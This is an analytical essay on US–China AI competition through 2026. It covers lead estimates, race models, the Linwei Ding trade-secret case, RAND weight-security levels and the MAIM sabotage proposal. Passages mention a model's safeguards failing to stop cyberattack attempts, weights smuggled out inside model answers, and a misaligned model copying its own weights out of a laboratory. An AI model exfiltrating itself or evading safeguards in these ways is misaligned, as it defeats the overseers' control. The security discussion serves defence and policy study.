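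The Chinese tests also check mostly for forbidden content. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing offices, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, the new flagship model of the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 is awkward for both sides of the debate because Moonshot built one of the world's best models under a licensing system that American companies would call crippling, but that system did little about the dangers that safety advocates worry about most.

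In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a former technology executive in China, calls the usual claim that China would not stop if the United States did "complete BS". Kyle Chan of Brookings writes that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and mainly want to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. If so, they might give up less by agreeing to a pause than Americans suppose. But DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's goal, and a Chinese company whose American competitors stopped would have a strong commercial reason to keep going. Nothing in China's rules suggests that Beijing would hold such a company back for America's sake. The talks of autumn 2026 began to test whether Beijing would do so in exchange for an American halt.

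### A short lead

Estimates of the lead in 2026 run from a few weeks to about a year, largely because people measure different things.

The most carefully explained figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing office. In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro and several American models nine sets of tasks. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

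p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model had about 14 times the odds. DeepSeek V4's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the lag at eight months.

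DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. They differ from CAISI's estimate because the two used different tests. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret so that nobody can train for it, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure. The Decoder thinks CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that an independent index shows the gap holding steady, while CAISI shows it widening.

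Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. After the model beat the best American ones in a test of building web pages, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

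A week later the British and American testers found a much larger gap in cyberattacks. They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to between 28 and 29. Two months earlier Anthropic's Dario Amodei had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The British office estimated that open-weight models in general were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

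By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The US lead in overall ability is probably four to nine months, with almost no lead in some everyday uses and a larger one in hacking. All of these figures compare released models, and neither country knows exactly what unreleased models the other's laboratories have.

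### The greater evil

Hawks rarely argue that AI is safe. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI faster, he judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a September 2025 essay, *Will AI’s Future be American?*, Cruz warned that a Chinese victory would bring a world order in which state surveillance and coercion eclipse freedom.

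The argument that a pause or regulation would let China win assumes that AI will give its owner a sudden and lasting advantage, since otherwise a lead of a few months would not decide the outcome. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how that belief spread among American officials, along with the expectation that AGI was close and would arrive abruptly. One phrase these officials picked up, "decisive strategic advantage," comes from Nick Bostrom, who used it in a book warning about superintelligence, so part of the hawks' case for hurrying came from safety advocates.

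The premise depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 40 percentage points and lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 4. The pause would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the Chinese lead. If a testing rule would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 1 point and lower the chance of catastrophe by half a point, the catastrophe would need to be only more than twice as bad. Someone who thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone will accept both measures, while someone who thinks it would cause a few serious accidents may accept neither. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, is among the hawks who take the possibility of extinction seriously.

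### A worked example

Say the United States is six months ahead and adopts a measure that costs its laboratories d months. Some share of Chinese progress, c, depends on copying American models and stops when those models stop improving. The lead afterward is

lead = 6 − d × (1 − c)

If both countries pause, they stand still together and the lead doesn't change.

| Measure | No dependence on copying (c = 0) | Half depends on copying (c = 0.5) |
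|---|---|---|
| Testing rule costing one month | US 5 months ahead | US 5.5 months ahead |
| Twelve-month pause by the US alone | China 6 months ahead | Level |
| Twelve-month pause kept by both | US 6 months ahead | US 6 months ahead |

The "China will win" argument is weak against the testing rule unless the one-month delays accumulate. If laboratories can keep working while the government tests a model, every release comes a month late, but the lead shrinks by only one month in total. If they have to stop work during each test, and they finish a new model every three months, the lead is gone after a year and a half. A sensible hawk would check which kind of rule Congress is considering before opposing it.

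The argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone. Even if half of Chinese progress depends on copying, a twelve-month pause would erase the entire six-month American lead. The United States could even fall behind. Chinese laboratories would begin the pause with six months of American work still to copy, so they might continue at full speed until they caught up, then drop to half speed. In that case they would finish the year three months ahead. American companies could prevent this only by also cutting off access to their existing models.

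Copying American models clearly helps Chinese developers, but nobody has shown that it accounts for half of their progress or any other particular share. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Z.AI missed the November 2026 release date planned for its next flagship model, partly because of the new safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI still released a smaller model that month with a new design of its own. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it also lost access to computing power abroad.

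The hawks' claim that Chinese laboratories depend on stolen American work is in tension with their warning that a pause would let China win. The more those laboratories depend on American work, the less they could gain while Americans stood still. A hawk can respond that copying helps China catch up and that it could then advance alone. That may be true, but it needs evidence from a laboratory that has taken the lead.

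A pause that both countries keep would preserve the American lead, so a hawk who opposes it has to argue that China would cheat. Vance raised this concern in his question to Douthat. The harm from cheating would depend on how quickly inspectors noticed it. If China secretly continued at half speed, the United States would lose six months of its lead in a year-long pause, but only a month and a half if it caught the cheating after three months and resumed work. Inspectors can count chips and watch data centers. They would have much more trouble detecting researchers improving algorithms on a small number of machines, and the better the algorithms got, the faster China could move once the pause ended.

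### Arbel and Tokson's objections

Arbel and Tokson attack the idea of an AI race. They write that the space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon, but AI has no finish line. A country that develops a weapon first has only a temporary advantage before the weapon spreads. To win permanently, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want this should say so openly.

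The hawks' argument doesn't require the race to have an end point, though. A temporary lead could be decisive if a war happened during it, and the tests of Kimi K3 suggest that a few months can make a large difference, with 20 successful break-ins against none. A country might also use its lead to build AI that improves itself, which would keep extending the lead. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish and that chips, factories and electricity would become the limits. They overstate the electricity point, writing that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total. Their general point about physical limits is reasonable, but it leaves open what a leader could do before reaching them.

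Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks, so faster American progress speeds up China's too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Hawks reply that this is a reason to stop the leaks through better security and action against distillation. They can also cite stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, where leads have lasted decades. Arbel and Tokson accept those examples but say those leads depend on factories and long manufacturing experience, which algorithms don't need. On that view, chip controls make more sense than racing to release new models.

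The last objection is the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke it to respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson say Americans may create a race by talking about one. If either country seemed close to a weapon that could cancel the other's nuclear deterrent, the threatened country might attack first. Hawks can answer that China's State Council announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, when few American politicians were talking about a race, and that not talking about a rivalry doesn't end it. That reply works against calls to stop competing altogether, but Arbel and Tokson want to keep the lead and still weigh the costs and benefits of regulation, as the federal government does for drugs and cars.

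### Models of racing

Mathematicians and philosophers had been studying the same problem for a decade. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams that can trade safety for speed. The fastest team wins, then either succeeds or causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Its chance of avoiding disaster is the safety level it chose, s, which ranges from 0 to 1. The teams also have a level of "enmity," e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival's safe victory, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

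Take two teams that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by Δ, on a scale where complete safety costs one unit of speed. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake the leader it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. It stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 percent.

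Hawks and safety advocates can both find support in this model. If a law forces only the leader to raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.5, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 80 percent. This result supports the case against unilateral rules. If the same law binds both teams, the leader still wins and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. The model also implies that hostile talk is itself dangerous, because greater enmity leaves the leader less room for safety.

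The model assumes that the race has a single finish line, which Arbel and Tokson deny. It also assumes that a leader will use its advantage to improve safety, but competition among American companies may prevent that. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, uses a different model in which the length of the race can vary. When the prize was near, teams that ignored safety won and society was worse off, but regulation helped only under certain combinations of risk and timing. In some long races, regulation did harm by discouraging risks worth taking. Neither model can be used to determine which case describes the United States and China, since nobody can measure enmity or how much safety measures slow development.

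### Rules as a source of trust

Other critics want to beat China and think regulation would help. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025), Autumn Dorsey of the conservative Heritage Foundation argued against a new attempt to block state laws. She wrote that Washington has to persuade people to use AI, while Beijing can order them to. In surveys she cited, 83 percent of people in China and 39 percent in the United States considered AI more helpful than harmful, and 81 percent of respondents said laws on its use would make them more willing to trust it. By the government's count, only about a tenth of American businesses had adopted AI. Dorsey would let Congress override state laws, but only after it passed national standards.

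Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, is harsher about the companies. In June 2025 he called the claim that regulation would lose the race a "fraud" by an industry that wanted profits (Axios). In Paris later that year he echoed Cruz's wording to reject his claim, saying that regulating AI "isn't a gift to China" (Sen. Chris Murphy's office, *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*). Murphy expects uncontrolled AI to destroy jobs, isolate young people and flood politics with fakes, and he thinks China would be glad to see it. He noted that Beijing regulates AI itself, though more lightly than the European Union. He wants the United States to win, but "not at any cost," as he wrote in an essay quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

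Cruz answers that existing laws on fraud, negligence, consumer protection and child safety already cover AI, and that only the largest companies can afford lawyers for 50 sets of new state laws. His alternative, the SANDBOX Act, would let developers apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct them, provided they controlled the risks and reported any incidents. His reply is a fairly good argument against a patchwork of state laws, but a weaker one against Dorsey's single national standard, which would also remove the patchwork.

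The evidence on trust is thinner than Dorsey suggests. Poll answers about regulation may not predict what people use, and orders from Beijing can't fully explain Chinese optimism about AI. According to Gioino, the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. DoorDash seems to consider trust where a mistake or leak would be expensive, and it chooses on price for other work.

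## 2024–2026: espionage trials and the security of US labs

Hawks and safety advocates who disagree about regulation mostly agree that American AI labs should guard their models better. They worry most about the models' weights, because anyone who copies them gets the result of the whole training run. RAND (2024), a research organization that has long worked for the Pentagon, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words.

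Hawks fear that a theft would give China the results of this investment. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Safety advocates fear that the developer would lose control of a dangerous model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a thief has no reputation to protect and can remove the model's refusals and share it with others.

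The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. Models from Meta and the French company Mistral did leak in 2023 and 2024, after the companies had shared copies with outsiders. The theft cases that reached American courts involved secrets other than model weights.

### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software for the chips in its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google logged file transfers, but copying through Notes helped him avoid detection.

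Ding took more than 1,000 files describing Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, the software that divides work among them and a network card that moves data between computers. A Chinese company would still have needed chips and engineers, but the files explained how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, knowledge that export controls on chips do not protect.

Within a month of the first upload, a Beijing startup called Rongshu had offered Ding about $14,800 a month to be its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He pitched it to investors in Beijing that November, and the company promised in one document to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While Ding was in China that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it seem that he was at work.

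Google noticed new uploads in early December. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google found the older uploads only at the end of the month, after learning about his pitch to investors. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight. Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and software that monitored transfers, but still took 19 months to discover the main theft.

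### Was he working for China?

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*. Espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, and theft up to 10. To prove espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that they don't have to show that the government sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

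Prosecutors had some evidence of a link to Beijing. Ding had cited China's national AI policy to investors, and in his application to a government talent program in Shanghai he had promised to help China match international levels of computing power. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says that he also meant to help two state-controlled organizations build a supercomputer and design chips. His lawyer told the jury that nothing showed Ding had intended to use the documents for his startup or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

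On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) says he stole the technology "on behalf of the Chinese government." This goes further than the charges, which accused him of intending to benefit the government, not of acting for it.

In August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because Ding had finished copying the files by spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with government bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that he had planned this from the start and that he had also downloaded the same files to his own laptop in December. Chhabria objected at a hearing that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage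 charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. In his view the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions stood, and Ding is appealing them. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

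Seven weeks later the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Beijing startup investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It acted under a 2023 law that covers foreigners who commit or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets, whether or not they have links to a government. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five organizations' stock or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MiraclePlus had agreed to fund Zhisuan in return for a 7 percent stake, but Ding was the only defendant.

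The Ding case supports the hawks' worry about Chinese theft more than their picture of spies working for the Chinese state. Beijing offered rewards to people who brought technology to China, and Ding applied for one, but only after he had copied the files. Whom a thief works for matters to a laboratory deciding what to defend against, because an ambitious engineer and a foreign intelligence service attack in different ways. A hawk might reply that this hardly matters if Chinese computing improves either way.

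### Other cases

Other prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 add little evidence that Beijing directs thefts from AI companies:

- Google's phone chips: in February 2026 prosecutors charged three Iranian nationals with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said confidential data had gone to Iran, not China.
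- Missile sensors: in 2025 a court sentenced Chenguang Gong, an engineer, to 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to California Insider. He had sought money from Chinese talent programs, but he pleaded guilty to theft, not espionage, and the secrets had nothing to do with AI.
- Pangang: in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against this Chinese state-owned company and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors had accused it of conspiring to steal DuPont's method for making white pigment. State ownership was never in doubt, and they still did not win a conviction.

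Some AI companies also accuse employees of taking secrets to American rivals. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential material before a planned move to OpenAI.

Court cases are a poor measure of state espionage because they include only the thieves who get caught. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A good intelligence service would leave less evidence. Prosecutors may also avoid charges that would force them to reveal how they caught a spy.

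### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study gave AI companies, hawks and safety advocates common terms for describing these threats. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They thanked the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, as well as Anne Neuberger and Chris Inglis, who both served as senior cybersecurity officials in the Biden White House.

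The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarizes in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen passwords. Others exploit the model itself, for instance by using its answers to build an imitation. An attacker can also break into a building, tamper with equipment before delivery or recruit an employee. The experts estimated how easily attackers of five strengths could carry out each attack.

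RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker. The table follows the definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
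| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading cyber powers |

Ding was an SL3 threat, an insider with permission to read what he copied. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, using techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and their size helps the defender. A thief could copy one terabyte in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the data center limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the copying would take almost 12 days, giving guards time to notice. But a company can't cut the connection entirely, because its model has to send answers to customers, and a thief might hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking the answers for hidden data, so that a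 secret theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

Research methods are much harder to protect, since an engineer can remember them or mention them at a conference. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's levels to such knowledge and found 44 ways to steal it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing eight months of unpublished improvements would be like doubling a laboratory's supply of chips. This would help Chinese developers who are short of chips, though they already find many improvements themselves or read about them in papers.

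### Where the laboratories stand

The security that leading companies publicly promise is closest to SL3. Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It doesn't cover states that develop new attacks specifically to use against the company. Anthropic expects to need protection against them later, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review. When the company adopted the standard in May 2025, it also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels by name.

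These are mostly companies' own descriptions of their security, and outsiders can't easily check them. The review criticizes Anthropic for describing its security effort only vaguely and setting no measurable threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments and that current protection might not stop sophisticated attackers. Some necessary improvements, such as securing buildings and the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

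### Proposals for better security

Government help with lab security has the broadest support. In October 2024 President Biden told intelligence agencies to make foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority and to warn the companies about threats. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration for classified channels to the agencies and faster security clearances. That June, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on the CCP joined two colleagues in proposing that the National Security Agency write a security guide for AI developers. The Trump White House has since promised to share intelligence about distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

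Secure data centers also appeal to both camps. In January 2025 Biden offered federal land for AI data centers whose developers met security conditions, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed high-security centers for the military and intelligence agencies. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and favors hardware built to keep anyone from extracting a model's weights.

Staff vetting is more contentious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the top two levels of protection for research methods would require vetting staff to government standards, and possibly government assistance. They do not say whether any laboratory should accept this, because that depends on how valuable the secrets are and who wants them. Ordinary companies can probably reach the third level, which includes a formal program against insider threats.

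Safety advocates have pushed hardest for mandatory reporting of breaches. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days in most cases. It covers the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to China without having to report it under that rule. In 2024, Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a federal database of AI security incidents with voluntary reporting. The ban on state AI laws that Ted Cruz promoted would have taken away safety advocates' main way of making reporting compulsory.

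### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Safety advocates want outsiders to test powerful models, and they want employees to be free to report dangers. Strict security makes both harder. For the highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated, shielded facilities, information divided among small groups, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Few people would then know everything a laboratory was doing, and an alarmed employee might have nobody outside the laboratory they could legally tell.

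Testers with security clearances could solve part of this problem. The American and British testing offices already examine models before release. But academics and the public would have to take the testers' word for the results, much as senators had to take the Air Force's word about Soviet missiles.

### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Tighter vetting also revives an argument over the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence investigation roughly every ten hours, according to California Insider. Many of the resulting prosecutions concerned professors who had not disclosed Chinese funding or jobs, and had little to do with spying. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and 148 defendants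 by late 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the 148.

Prosecutors in the Justice Department's China Initiative accused Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by hiding contracts with a Chinese university. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reports that a judge acquitted him in September 2021 after finding the evidence of bad intent unconvincing. When the department ended the program, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no prosecutions based on bias, but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

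The Ding case raised the same suspicion. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding's lawyers later argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Chhabria rejected that claim and accepted the prosecutors' other reasons for the removals, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026).

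Hawks have their own reason to avoid judging people by ancestry. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Driving them out would help China more than most thefts would. Vetting can look at conduct instead. Ding had hidden two outside jobs, spent almost five months in China while copying files, and asked a colleague to fake his attendance. Checks on outside work and unusual file transfers could have exposed him without treating every Chinese-born engineer as a suspect.

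### Open weights and the race

RAND notes that once a company has released a model's weights, guarding its own copies has no value. Many hawks also want American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones abroad, which means giving the weights to everyone, including China's military. They can defend this if the open models are weaker than the secret ones. But open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, so a stolen model might give a thief an advantage only until open ones catch up. Security therefore delays the spread of dangerous abilities more than it prevents it, though the delay can be long enough to matter in a cyberattack.

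A longer-term disagreement concerns what laboratories would do with better security. Suppose again that the United States is six months ahead and that half of China's progress comes from copying. If perfect security ended the copying, Chinese laboratories would make six months of progress in the next year and the American lead would grow to twelve months. American laboratories could then pause for a year and still be six months ahead. Without that security, the United States would at best be level with China after the same pause. In practice, security would achieve less, because protecting the weights does not stop distillation.

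The extra lead makes it easier to be cautious, but it doesn't oblige anyone to be. The *SL5 Standard* is largely for a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research, when using a model internally could be worth more than selling it. Such a laboratory could speed up its work in secret, and outsiders would have few ways to tell whether it was also taking more risks. The 2026 version includes no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, although many defenses against foreign spies would also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out of the laboratory.

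## 2024–2026: misaligned AGI as a threat or as a weapon

Hawks want American AI labs guarded because they expect future models to be far more powerful than today's. They disagree about how such models would affect the balance of power and whether anyone could control them.

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five problems that AGI could create for national security. A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon," or economic and military power might shift more gradually. Amateurs might learn to build weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act on their own. And countries might destabilize the world by racing for AGI or by fearing that a rival already had it. Mitre and Predd warned that a plan for one of these problems can make another worse. A crash program to build the wonder weapon, for instance, leaves less time to make the AI controllable and gives China a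 reason to attack the program.

### AGI as a weapon to be won

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published a book-length online essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon after. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive and might let whoever held it destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

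The comparison leaves out the time needed to build weapons and train people to use them. The coalition had already done both, whereas a superintelligence would start with designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap within years, and he thinks superhuman hacking might make even a few months' lead decisive. Arbel and Tokson doubt that hacking could disarm China, because many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks.

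Aschenbrenner takes misalignment more seriously than most people who talk about a race. In a summary that Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces, he calls reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem," though he thinks it can be solved. Like the safety advocates who support chip controls, he wants a long lead partly to make time for safety work. He hopes for a lead of about two years, which would let the United States delay by six months at the most dangerous point, or move much of its computing power from building stronger models to making them safe. He calls an early safety treaty "fanciful," since either side could gain a huge advantage by cheating for a few months. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

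The US lead over China in late 2026 was probably four to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up at least two-thirds of it. Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning therefore has to find a way to greatly lengthen the lead or reconsider a treaty.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China have been less accurate than his general prediction of fast progress. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without public proof of such a leak, though one might have stayed secret. He also thought that electricity and construction would limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and that China had a good chance of making enough chips within a few years. Chinese developers were still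 complaining of a chip shortage in 2026.

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, put AGI first among that year's recommendations. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, but did not mention alignment. The government would give AI and data-center companies long-term contracts, and the Pentagon would give the program's orders its highest priority rating, so that suppliers filled them before others.

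It also did not establish that China was running such a program. The original Manhattan Project turned out to be racing a German effort that barely existed. But some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and Beijing could take over their work faster than Germany could have revived its own program.

Military writers have tried to combine the two fears. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Marine Corps University's website, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would let the free world win the race to AGI and avert the risks to the winner.

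### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner mentioned in a footnote that countries would be tempted to disable each other's data centers before one of them gained a permanent lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a plan based on such sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had chaired the AI commission. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI companies and the Pentagon. Two months before the paper came out, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war."

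They call their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. It starts from the fear that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other, and that everyone might die if the country lost control of the AI. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome is more likely.

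The next step is that stopping it would be fairly easy. Data centers are large, visible and full of delicate equipment. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be open to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Espionage: reading developers' messages and learning what they are building.
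2. Covert sabotage: quietly corrupting training data or model weights, or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks: shutting down a data center's cooling or its power plant.
4. Physical attacks: bombing the data center or the power plant.
5. Wider hostilities: threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

If each government knows that its rivals can escalate through these steps, it expects them to wreck any attempt at dominance and so doesn't try. The standoff would not need a treaty at first. It would delay superintelligence and give countries a reason to accept inspections, since proving that their data centers were harmless would make an attack on them less likely.

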